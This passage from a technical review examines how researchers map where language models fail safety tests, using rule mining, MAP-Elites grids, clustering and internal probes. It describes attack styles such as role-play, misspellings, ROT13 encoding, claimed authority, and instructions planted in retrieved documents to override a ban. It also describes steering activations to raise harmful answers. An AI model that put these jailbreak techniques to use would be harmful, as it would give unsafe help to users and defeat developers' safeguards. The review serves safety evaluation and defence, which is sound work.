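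An ordinary decision tree did worst, with 82.6% accuracy on 281 new messages. The published figures imply that 61 were attempts, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored 78.3%. A random forest, which averages many trees, reached 90.0%, and logistic regression reached 89.0%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the tree overfitted. They used the software's default settings, which normally don't limit a tree's depth, so the result is better evidence about unpruned trees than about trees in general.

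*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) uses documents as the conditions of its rules. A retrieval-augmented system looks up documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Under each rule, the output always has a certain property when the prompt includes a particular set of documents, regardless of which other retrieved documents it includes. The property can be anything a program can check, such as the presence of a phone number. Each rule applies to one question and must hold in 100% of cases, so the misspelled role-play region, at 45%, would not qualify.

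The search starts with all the documents and works down to smaller sets. If the output lacks the property for one set, the program can skip every smaller set inside it, because a rule must also hold for all larger sets. The program reports only minimal rules, those that contain no smaller valid rule.

*RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) presents a later tool from the same group that applies this to safety. In one example, a developer has told a model not to give out contact details for banks. The tester asks for a bank's phone number and plants instructions to ignore the ban in two of the retrieved documents. With a weaker model, the tool found one rule, which included both documents, so neither was enough alone to override the ban. With stronger models it found no rules, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness.

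That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. Every rule has to hold for the full set of documents, so a single safe response to that set eliminates every possible rule. The search then ends without testing any smaller set, and one of those might still make the model reveal the number. The model's response to the full set might also change from run to run.

Other methods explain or predict failures without producing rules about regions. *DDOR* (2026) removes pieces of a harmless prompt that the model refuses until it finds a smallest fragment that still triggers the refusal. This explains one prompt at a time, though a fragment that turns up repeatedly would be a good candidate for a feature. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes prompts that produced no failures in five attempts and ranks them by how likely they are to fail in further attempts.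 The top 10% contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for a Qwen model and 18.7% for a Gemma model. Those figures correspond to lifts of about 2.5 and 1.9, but a ranking doesn't tell a developer what the risky prompts have in common. (The "rule tree" in *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) is something else again, a defence that inserts punctuation into prompts to disrupt attacks.)

Decision trees can also split on plain-language questions. In *ACT* (2025), a language model answers a question about the text at each split, whereas older trees check for particular words. Word-based trees have trouble with negation, irony and rephrasing, which *ACT* notes are especially common in its spam, jailbreak and film-review data. *ACT* classifies the texts themselves, but the same technique applied to graded responses could produce a rule such as "the request is framed as fiction", which no list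 of words captures. Because a language model would answer the questions, each condition in the rule would have its own error rate, in addition to the grader's.

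## What do grid maps of failures show?

Decision trees and rule miners select which features to combine, but for a grid map the tester chooses two or three features as axes, divides each into categories or intervals, and colours every cell by the result found there. These maps are quick to read but easy to misread. Most published grids come from a search method called MAP-Elites, which keeps only the most harmful result it has found in each cell.

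### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, designed the method for problems such as finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. Applied to prompts, it works like this:

1. **Choose the axes.** They might be type of harm and writing style.
2. **Divide them into cells.** Ten types of harm and ten styles make 100 cells.
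3. **Place some starting prompts.** The target model answers each one, a grader scores the answer for harm, and the program stores the prompt in the cell that matches its features.
4. **Alter a stored prompt.** The program picks a filled cell at random and changes its prompt, or combines it with another.
5. **Grade the response.** The new prompt gets a harm score and a cell, which may be different from its parent's.
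6. **Keep the higher score.** The new prompt goes into the cell if the cell is empty or if it beats the prompt already there. The program discards the loser.
7. **Repeat** steps 4 to 6 until the budget runs out.

A prompt competes only with others in its own cell, so one very effective attack can't fill the whole collection. STELLAR-D's archive prevents this by requiring a minimum distance between prompts. But if a cell holds a prompt that scored 0.7, the map doesn't change when the model firmly refuses the next fifty prompts that land there.

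According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty because nothing can fit it, as with a robot whose height and weight are physically incompatible, or because the search failed to find something that does. An empty cell in a map of failures therefore does not prove that the model is safe there.

### Rainbow Teaming and its successors

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues applied MAP-Elites to red-teaming language models in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). Their grid had ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role-play and misspellings. In each round, the program picked a stored prompt and a destination cell, favouring cells with low harm scores. One language model rewrote the prompt to fit the destination cell's risk category and attack style. Another compared the target model's responses to the new prompt and to the one already in that cell, and the program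 kept whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

The researchers compared prompts with each other instead of scoring them on a fixed scale, because once a stored prompt has the maximum score, a better one can't score higher. They also chose the cell for each prompt in advance, so they didn't need to classify finished prompts. As a result, each cell shows the features that were requested, which the finished prompt may lack.

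After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Samvelyan and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the denominator is the 100 winners and not the prompts tried. Each cell had about 20 candidates on average. If every candidate had an independent 12% chance of success, 92% of the cells would still end up with a successful prompt. (The real candidates were not independent, since the search builds on what worked, so 12% is not an estimate of their success rate.)

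*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts. It keeps every prompt for which the grader puts the probability of an unsafe response above 0.6. On one model, Ministral-8B, it collected about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The larger archive makes it much easier to see what the successful prompts in a cell have in common, but it still doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out every prompt that scored 0.6 or less. Dang and colleagues also tested versions that pick one prompt per cell, either the highest-scoring or the median, but even the median comes only from prompts that passed the threshold. *T-MAP* (2026) applies a grid of risk category and attack style to agents that can use software tools.

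### Three models on one grid

Munshi and colleagues made the most ambitious grid maps so far, aiming to show the shape of each model's failures and not just collect varied attacks. Both axes run from 0 to 1. Indirection measures how far a prompt is from asking plainly, with metaphorical and hypothetical requests at the far end. Authority measures how much official standing the user claims, from none to that of an administrator. Dividing each axis into 25 intervals gives 625 cells.

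The researchers started with 100 prompts and ran 15,000 rounds for each target model. Half of the alterations moved a prompt along one of the axes. The others paraphrased it, swapped names or nouns, added an adversarial string, or blended it with another prompt. GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the alterations and scored each prompt's indirection and authority, even though it was also one of the three targets.

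Two graders, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each response in ten categories of harm. The highest category score was the prompt's "alignment deviation", and a cell counted as failing if its stored prompt scored above 0.5.

| Target model | Filled cells | Failing cells | Failing share of filled cells | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
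| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Llama-3-8B's map is almost uniformly red. On GPT-OSS-20B's map, the failing cells cluster where requests are direct and claim little or moderate authority, and also where the claimed authority is greatest. Safe cells are mixed in with the failing ones, so a small change in a prompt's position can reverse the result. GPT-5-Mini's map is nearly flat.

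All three maps also have narrow horizontal bands where the score changes abruptly at certain levels of authority. Munshi and colleagues interpret these bands as thresholds at which a model recognises authority. The bands could also come from how GPT-5-Mini rated authority. If it gave certain ratings more often than others, the rows in between would have received fewer prompts, and a row with fewer prompts tends to have a lower maximum score.

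### Why 93.9% is not a failure rate

In the invented data, all four combinations of role-play and misspelling contain failures, so a MAP-Elites map of those 1,000 prompts would show 100% of cells failing, even though the model fails on 10% of the prompts. The map would also hide the main finding, because the cell with a 45% failure rate would look the same as the cell with a 4.8% rate.

The number of cells that show a failure depends on how many prompts the tester tries. The table shows the chance that each cell contains at least one failure after 10, 50 or 100 random prompts.

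| Cell | Failure rate | After 10 prompts | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-play and misspelled | 45.0% | 99.7% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Role-play only | 10.5% | 67.0% | 99.6% | >99.9% |
| Misspelled only | 5.0% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |
| Neither | 4.8% | 38.9% | 91.5% | 99.3% |

After ten prompts per cell, the map still gives some idea of which cells are worse. After a hundred, the differences have disappeared.

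Llama-3-8B's 15,100 prompts filled 394 cells, an average of 38 per cell. If they had been spread evenly and each had an independent 7% chance of failing, about 94% of the cells would have contained a failure. The true failure rate in that test may have been much higher, but the map can't show it. Using human labels, Wan and colleagues measured a 5.0% failure rate for the same model on different prompts. This doesn't conflict with the map result, because their rate counts responses, while the map counts cells in which at least one attempt worked.

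In Munshi and colleagues' baseline, randomly written prompts filled only 33 cells on Llama-3-8B, and 30 of those were failing. The 15,000 prompts averaged about 455 per cell, so a failure rate of around half a percent would be enough to produce that result.

Keeping the maximum also favours the grader's mistakes, since a single false alarm among 38 tries is enough to mark a cell as failing.

The best attack found in a cell is only a lower bound on how bad the cell can be, as Shihab and Afrin (2026) point out in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They studied models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, but the same reasoning applies to any grid of this kind. They also distinguish the share of cells the search visited from the share where it found an exploit.

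A developer who has fixed nearly all the cells in a grid can't assume that only minor weaknesses are left, because a single missed cell can be the worst one. Shihab and Afrin built an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities and "repaired" each cell once the search had visited it. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining cell still had 62% of the original maximum severity.

### Two searches, two maps

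Munshi and colleagues gave other attack methods the same budget of 15,000 queries and placed their prompts on the same grid. In PAIR, one language model keeps refining a prompt in response to the target's answers. TAP does this along several branches at once and drops the unpromising ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, the methods gave very different pictures:

| Method | Filled cells | Failing cells | Failing share of filled cells |
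|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MAP-Elites | 227 | 146 | 64.3% |
| PAIR | 395 | 73 | 18.5% |
| TAP | 160 | 68 | 42.5% |
| Random prompts | 5 | 3 | 60.0% |

The MAP-Elites map suggests that GPT-OSS-20B is unsafe in most of the places tested, but someone with only the PAIR map would conclude that it is safe in most of them. Both maps use the same axes, scoring and threshold.

Munshi and colleagues interpret the 64.3% as favouring MAP-Elites, which found more failures per cell explored. It did find twice as many failing cells, so PAIR must have missed at least half of them, by leaving them empty or storing only safe results there. But PAIR filled 168 more cells. MAP-Elites also made more attempts per filled cell (about 67 against 38), which by itself raises the share of failing cells, so the share depends as much on the search as on the model.

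A tester can compare two models' grids only if the search tested each cell about equally for both models, and equal total budgets don't ensure that. GPT-5-Mini's prompts, for example, covered twice as many cells as GPT-OSS-20B's. If a cell is empty in one map and failing in the other, that isn't evidence that the models differ.

(The comparison on Llama-3-8B has a different problem. For GCG, an attack that uses the target's internals to build an adversarial string, the paper lists 7.2% coverage and 173 failing cells. But 7.2% of 625 is only 45 cells, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.)

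### A maximum of exactly 0.50

MAP-Elites, PAIR and TAP all peaked at a score of exactly 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini. Munshi and colleagues describe this as a hard ceiling and the model's behaviour as uniformly moderate. The scoring scale is a simpler explanation, because it would be odd for a property of the model to stop three different attacks at the same round number.

The paper's settings weight the graders' votes and their average probability equally. If the score is half the share of "unsafe" votes plus half the average probability, a response that both graders vote safe can't score above 0.50. GPT-5-Mini's 0.50 ceiling would then mean only that the graders never voted its responses unsafe. GCG also stopped at 0.5 on GPT-OSS-20B, although other methods reached 1.00 on that model.

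The meaning of "probability" is also unclear. The graders gave a confidence score with each verdict. If that score measures confidence in the verdict itself, a response that both graders are certain is safe would get 0.50, and GPT-5-Mini's mean of 0.47 would indicate very safe behaviour rather than moderate misbehaviour. This wouldn't easily explain the scores near zero on GPT-OSS-20B's map, but 0.50 still shouldn't be read as "halfway to harmful". The absence of failing cells remains good evidence that GPT-5-Mini resisted these attacks.

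### Do failure regions survive a defence?

Munshi and colleagues also tested three defences that act on the prompt. A filter for statistically unusual text left 76.5% of the failing cells still failing, paraphrasing left 70.0%, and a "constitutional" defence based on written principles left 27.3%. They conclude that continuous defences shrink the failing regions but don't eliminate them.

The mathematical argument for persistence is in a paper by an overlapping group, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*. Let f(x) be the harm score of a prompt x, τ the threshold for harm, and D a defence that rewrites each prompt before it reaches the model. The theorem makes these assumptions:

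- D is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- D leaves every safe prompt (one with a score below τ) unchanged.
- The space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, and f changes gradually across it.
- Some prompts are safe and some are unsafe.

A gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one passes through a prompt that scores exactly τ. D leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, so it must leave this boundary prompt unchanged too. D therefore can't bring every prompt below the threshold.

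Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, so the argument holds if the assumptions do. But this part of the argument matters little in practice. Suppose the prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's harm score equals its position, and τ is 0.5. A defence could leave prompts up to 0.5 unchanged and move each prompt x above 0.5 to 1 − x, so that 0.8 becomes 0.2. This defence is continuous and makes every prompt safe except the one at exactly 0.5.

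For a whole region to stay unsafe, harm must rise more steeply than the defence can reduce it:

G > ℓ × (K + 1)

G is the steepness of the harm score at the boundary. K is the most that D stretches the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the most that the score changes per unit of distance as D moves a prompt. In the example, all three equal 1, and since 1 is not greater than 2, the theorem doesn't predict a persistent region. For Llama-3-8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimate G at about 5 and ℓ at about 1, with K set to 1, which satisfies the condition. However, the values of ℓ and K are for a hypothetical defence.

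They also ran a test on a new grid for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 82 filled cells, 66 of them unsafe. The defences were calculations on the finished grid that moved each cell to a new position and took the score there. A smooth defence that moved cells almost sideways, barely towards safety, left 68 cells unsafe on a smoothed version of the grid. The theorem had predicted only three of those. Defences that could jump up to five cells left three cells unsafe, and those that could jump up to eight left none. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only continuous defences.

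Real protections often respond abruptly to small changes in a prompt. Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover safety training, blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, filters on the model's output, or human review. OpenAI's service, which rejected many of the ASTRAL prompts outright, is also outside its scope, as is any filter for unusual text that uses a yes-or-no cutoff. The theorem also doesn't apply when no prompt exceeds the threshold, as with GPT-5-Mini at 0.5. To test it on that model, Bhatt and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.30, and 7 of the 14 filled cells then counted as unsafe.

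### Other axes, and groups instead of cells

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used axes that are easier to act on. Its grid had 216 cells, one for each combination of six attack strategies, six text encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The encodings include ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The search filled 36 cells (16.7%).

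Results differed across the four target models, all fairly old. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.8 out of 1 when a hypothetical scenario was combined with ROT13. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.8 on direct requests in ROT13 and on Leetspeak requests framed as a longer conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0.4, the score for an ambiguous answer. Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training, complied under every strategy.

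A developer could turn a result such as "hypothetical scenario and ROT13" almost directly into a rule. But the grader only looked for refusal phrases, and Mitra found that it misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 responses. Every prompt also used the same placeholder request for "something harmful", which has no specifically dangerous answer. The map therefore shows where refusal phrases disappear, and it would need real requests and a better grader to show where responses become harmful. Claude's responses all scored 0.4, which gave the search nothing to improve on, so its flat map may reflect a coarse scale as well as a cautious model.

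Fixed axes also limit what a search can discover, because two quite different attacks may share a cell. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, instead let groups form during the search. Their program, ToxSearch-S, puts a prompt in a "species" if it is close enough to the species' most successful member. It measures closeness by the prompt's meaning and the kinds of toxicity in the response.

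One study compared ToxSearch-S with RainbowPlus on Llama 3.1 8B, using seven runs of 1,000 evaluations for each method. The highest toxicity reached did not differ significantly, but seven runs are too few to rule out a modest difference. RainbowPlus's 50 most toxic prompts were more widely spread in meaning, while those from ToxSearch-S formed more separate clusters, so which method found more variety depends on the measure.

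Changing how the program measures similarity can also change the groups, or species, that it forms. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared two measures on the same 3,139 prompts. Comparing the prompts' meanings gave groups that mostly kept to one topic. Checking whether prompts logically implied each other, combined with a method that links prompts through chains of neighbours, gave a few large groups with mixed topics. Keeping more species did not reliably make the most successful prompts more varied. A count of species therefore has the same weakness as a count of failing cells, because both depend on how someone drew the boundaries.

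### From worst cases to rates

A grid can show failure rates if the tester draws several random prompts for each cell and keeps all the results. The tester picks harmful requests at random and has a generator write each one to fit the cell, without showing it which earlier prompts succeeded. The tester then checks which cell each finished prompt belongs in and sends it to the target once. The cell's colour shows the number of failures divided by the number of prompts, which is the precision of a rule that describes the cell.

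The number of queries a grid map needs depends mainly on how many cells it has. Munshi and colleagues' budget of 15,000 queries would allow 24 prompts in each of 625 cells. For a cell with a true failure rate of 10%, the typical chance error would be about 6 percentage points, and a cell with no failures in 24 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to about 12%. Merging the cells into a 5 × 5 grid would lose detail that 24 prompts per cell can't reliably show, but it would allow 600 prompts per cell and reduce the error to about 1.2 points.

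On a small grid, MAP-Elites may not be the best way to find failures. Shihab and Afrin's grid for real reward models had 25 cells. With equal budgets, random changes and a systematic run through the grid each found exploits in 12 cells, while MAP-Elites found them in 10. A search like MAP-Elites is more useful when the grid is large or successful prompts are rare.

Researchers can also easily log every attempt during a search, including those that MAP-Elites discards. A failure rate calculated from that log would usually be too high, like any raw rate from a search, but the number of attempts in each cell is still useful. A cell with no failures after 200 attempts is much better evidence of safety than one with no failures after two, but a standard MAP-Elites map gives both the same colour.

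## Can failures be grouped without features fixed in advance?

Rules and grids can only describe failures using features that someone chose to record. If a model tends to comply with requests written as customer complaints, but nobody recorded which prompts were complaints, no decision tree will find the pattern. The alternative is to group prompts by similarity first, then work out what each group has in common.

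Failures can be grouped without features fixed in advance, usually in three steps. An embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred or more numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups embeddings that lie close together. Finally, a language model reads examples from each group and describes the group in a sentence. Before language models were good enough for this last step, *Domino* (2022) took its descriptions from a prepared list, choosing the phrase whose embedding best matched the group's average. Researchers call this approach slice discovery, where a slice is a group of inputs on which a model does unusually badly.

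### Descriptions wider or narrower than their groups

Suppose the tester in the invented example had recorded no features and clustered only the 100 failures. One cluster holds 40 of them, and 36 of those are misspelled role-play prompts. A language model might describe the cluster as "requests to play a character". That description fits all 40 failures but leaves out the misspellings, so it also covers prompts outside the region where the tested model is weak.

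The description can be tested by giving only it to a person or model that has not seen the cluster and asking for new prompts that fit it. A language model would probably write them without spelling mistakes. About five of 50 correctly spelled prompts would fail (10.5%), which is close to the overall rate. Prompts written from the description "misspelled requests to play a character" would produce about 22 failures in 50. Fifty prompts are enough to distinguish the two descriptions.

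A description can also be too narrow. If the cluster happened to contain many pirates, the language model might write "misspelled requests to play a pirate". New prompts written from that description would fail 45% of the time, so the description would pass the test, even though pirates have nothing to do with the weakness. To catch this, the tester also needs prompts that change one condition at a time, such as misspelled requests to play a nurse. If those fail just as often, the tester can remove "pirate" from the description.

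Descriptions of failure groups are often too broad. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often missed an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected new photographs matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below its usual level.

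| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---:|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery program | 49% |
| Random sample of the model's errors | 35% |

Across the two programs, 61% of the descriptions were correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were no more likely to be correct, at 60%. Johnson and colleagues think a description can fit its group and still be wrong because the programs look for groups with many errors. The programs may therefore pick out the errors from a larger set of similar photographs on which the model does fine. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the groups.

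The model in that study was an object detector, but the same thing can easily happen with a language model's refusals, especially if the tester clusters only the failures.

A tester can mark every old prompt that fits the description, including those the model refused, instead of writing new ones. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for this, SemSlicer, and treats slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses that still need checking. In the invented data, "requests to play a character" fits 300 prompts, of which 66 (22%) led to failures. Marking old prompts is quicker than collecting new responses, but it reuses the data that suggested the description.

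### ProbeLLM

The most complete system of this kind is ProbeLLM, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, built to find recurring errors in language models' answers. It mainly studies wrong answers to factual, reasoning and programming questions, and not refusals. It works like this:

1. **Start from known questions.** The program takes questions from five existing benchmarks until it has some that the target model gets wrong.
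2. **Choose between exploring and refining.** Exploration asks for a question on a topic unlike those already covered. Refinement makes small changes to an earlier question, such as swapping a name.
3. **Choose which earlier question to build on.** The questions form a tree, in which each new question branches off an older one.
4. **Write and verify the new question.** A language model writes it, using web search and a programming environment to work out the correct answer. A second model compares the target's answer with that one.
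5. **Embed the failures.** For each wrong answer, a language model describes what went wrong. The program embeds the question and this description together, so that failures can end up close to each other because the mistake was similar and not only the topic.
6. **Cluster them.** The clustering method, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups and leaves isolated failures out as noise.
7. **Describe each cluster.** A language model sees a few failures from the centre of the cluster and some from its edge. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the target answered correctly.

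Steps 2 and 3 both use a score that balances success so far against lack of testing:

score = failure rate + β × √(log(visits to parent) / visits to branch)

Suppose one branch has produced six failures in ten visits and another has produced one in two, and β is 0.5. Their scores are 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 and 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06. The program picks the second branch because its failure rate is still uncertain after only two visits.

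Step 7's comparison with nearby successes is the most useful idea here for mapping refusals. If the language model in the invented example were given a misspelled role-play prompt that led to a failure alongside a correctly spelled one that the target refused, it would be much less likely to leave out the misspellings.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, with 100 steps of search on each benchmark. Between 31% and 90% of the generated questions produced wrong answers, depending on the model and benchmark. (These come from a search for failures, so they are not ordinary error rates.) For four of the models, they compared the clusters with those from the benchmarks' own questions:

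| Target model | Clusters from benchmarks | Average size | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

For Llama, both sets of clusters contain about 240 failures, but ProbeLLM's form 19 groups instead of four. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of finer and more varied failure patterns. Some of the extra groups may come from the search, though, because refinement writes several versions of one question, and these will form a tight cluster of their own if the model gets them wrong.

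Some clusters covered topics that hardly any tester would have thought of. For example, one cluster for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a type of spectroscopy.

HDBSCAN left 32% to 51% of the failures unclustered on the five models for which the paper reports this. The clusters also depended somewhat on HDBSCAN's settings. Huang and colleagues tried a range of settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one of them. On average, these pairs shared a cluster under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the model. They call this stable, although at the low end the average pair did not share a cluster under almost half of the settings.

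Human reviewers judged about 94% of the questions answerable and 94% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with every automatic judge verdict they checked. They also rated the descriptions as faithful and useful. These ratings are encouraging, but in the study of photographs, a description that fit its group well was not necessarily correct. Failure rates on new questions written from the descriptions alone would be better evidence.

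ProbeLLM relies on questions with known answers, and Huang and colleagues leave open-ended tasks for later work. A test of refusals has no reference answer, so the grader's errors would affect the clusters. Step 5 would also need some thought, because "the model complied with a harmful request" describes every failure. Only details of how the model complied, such as staying in character or adding a warning first, would help separate the groups.

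Another way to include the result in the embedding is to add it as a number. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) does this to compare how well two language models predict ordinary text. It represents each word in its context by 768 numbers for meaning and two for the probabilities that the models gave it. Two numbers among 770 would have little influence, so the method scales those two up to make 70% of the total magnitude.

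They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each list of numbers as a sum of a few components chosen from a set of 3,000. Each component defines a group, and a word can belong to several groups, unlike in ordinary clustering. The groups were very specific, such as one for "were" in phrases like "if you were". A language model labelled each group and then checked its label against the examples. Tjuatja and Neubig still had to rewrite some labels by hand and discard groups that made no sense. The method could probably also group prompts by refusal if a grader's harm score replaced the probabilities, but they did not try this.

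### Fewer labels and known patterns

Once a tester has a group in mind, someone has to decide which prompts belong to it. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce that work with active learning, in which a person labels only the examples that would be most useful for training a program. They used online comments from a data set for detecting toxic language. People had already defined the groups, which included comments that mention women and comments that other readers disagreed with. A small classifier learned to recognise each group from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B.

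The best strategy was to request labels for the comments the classifier was least certain about. For the "disagree" group, it reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels, or 2%. On several groups, 2% to 10% of the labels were enough for competitive accuracy.

The number of labels needed varied a lot. Groups with typical vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, needed a few hundred, while a simpler classifier barely improved at recognising the "disagree" and "sad" groups with fewer than 1,000. The 85.8% came from a network that needed careful tuning. The paper does not give the share of comments in the "disagree" group, so it is unclear how much better 85.8% is than always answering "no". The experiment measures how many labels a program needs to learn to recognise a group that someone has already identified. It does not test whether the program can find a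 new group, or whether errors are more common within a group.

Testing whether a method can discover failure patterns requires data in which the patterns are already known. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) used school mathematics problems labelled by skill and exam questions labelled by subject. It counted a label as a failure pattern if the model got at least 33% of the questions with that label wrong. On the school problems, GPT-4o had one such pattern, which contained 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together contained 37.6%.

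They then hid the labels and tried four automatic methods. A language model scored how closely the generated descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and ask what they had in common. It did quite well, scoring between 2.9 and 4.5 depending on the model and data. IntegrAI, which clusters embeddings and refines each description with counterexamples, never scored above 3.25. At a score of 3, descriptions often left out something important. A second embedding method scored between 1.7 and 4.5, so methods that use embeddings don't always do badly. Methods lost no points for describing groups that were not real, so the scores don't measure how often they found false patterns.

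Stringham and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of failure patterns help people. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students and their friends, judged whether they should use a language model for each of 20 exam questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen participants got better at predicting where the model would fail.

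The improvement was uneven. Participants' accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not clearly fit them, so the problem of wide descriptions also arises in how readers use them. The study had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without teaching, so some of the gain could come from practice.

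Written descriptions seem to explain failures better than raw examples do. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, found that people understood a text classifier's systematic errors over 25% better from descriptions than from examples of each cluster.

### Predicting failures from inside the model

All these embeddings come from the text of a prompt or an answer. If the target's weights are open, a tester can also use the model's internal activity. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and ran them on five open-weight models. For each attempt, they recorded the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. They trained probes to predict from this activity whether the HarmBench classifier would label the response a success.

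The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. So a model's state before it starts to answer contains a good deal of information about whether it will refuse.

The data had equal numbers of successes and failures, though. As with graders, false alarms would matter more in an ordinary test. If 5% of prompts succeeded, only about 17% of the prompts flagged by a probe with 80% accuracy would actually succeed.

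Kirch and colleagues found a more serious limit when they left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy was mostly below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Ministral-8B, a model without dedicated safety training, was the exception. These results suggest that different attacks work through different internal patterns, though the researchers note that a common pattern might exist that their probes were too simple to detect. A probe used for mapping therefore covers the kinds of attack it was trained on and should not be trusted much beyond them.

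A probe may also pick up something that accompanies success without causing it. To test this, Kirch and colleagues changed the model's internal activity while it answered 100 plain harmful requests, pushing it towards or away from what the probe associated with success. Pushing towards success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and pushing away reduced it about as well as extra safety training did. They kept only changes that left the model's score on a general knowledge test roughly intact, so the effect did not come simply from breaking the model. The interventions show that these internal patterns can affect refusal, but they do not prove that each successful prompt worked through them, since an artificial change may put the model into a state that no prompt would.

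The later paper *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a defence that skips parts of the model whose activity looks typical of a jailbreak. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless ones normally. But the 78 include cases of disrupted output, so garbled text also counted as a successful defence.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) switched off the three internal features most closely linked to each of four successful attacks, but this did not restore refusal in any of them. They conclude that attacks work through many pathways at once. This fits the weak transfer between methods, but four successful attacks on one old model are very little evidence.

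*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measures two probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Task | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful against harmless prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| One harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |

The early probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at detecting harm, apparently because it had learned a lot about where a text came from. The middle probe did detect harm and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of 300 prompts from an attack that adapted to it. These probes are meant to detect harmful requests, not to predict which attacks succeed, but any probe used to build a map could also learn to recognise a collection if most of the successful attacks in its training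 data came from it.

None of these probes produces a written description of what the risky prompts have in common. Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to produce one in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, where a scenario is the context that an attacker puts around a harmful request. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's activity into many concepts, then look for concepts that make the model less likely to refuse when artificially strengthened. A language model turns each of these concepts into a description of a scenario, and the researchers check whether prompts that fit the description activate the original concept.

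Adding the scenarios to six existing attack methods raised average success rates by up to 18.2 percentage points on three open models, and the scenarios also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A tester may therefore be able to find candidate weaknesses inside an open model and check them on a closed one. However, at least one attack did worse with the added scenarios, and the increases in attack success do not measure how often models fail in a given scenario.

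### Groups, probes or feature rules?

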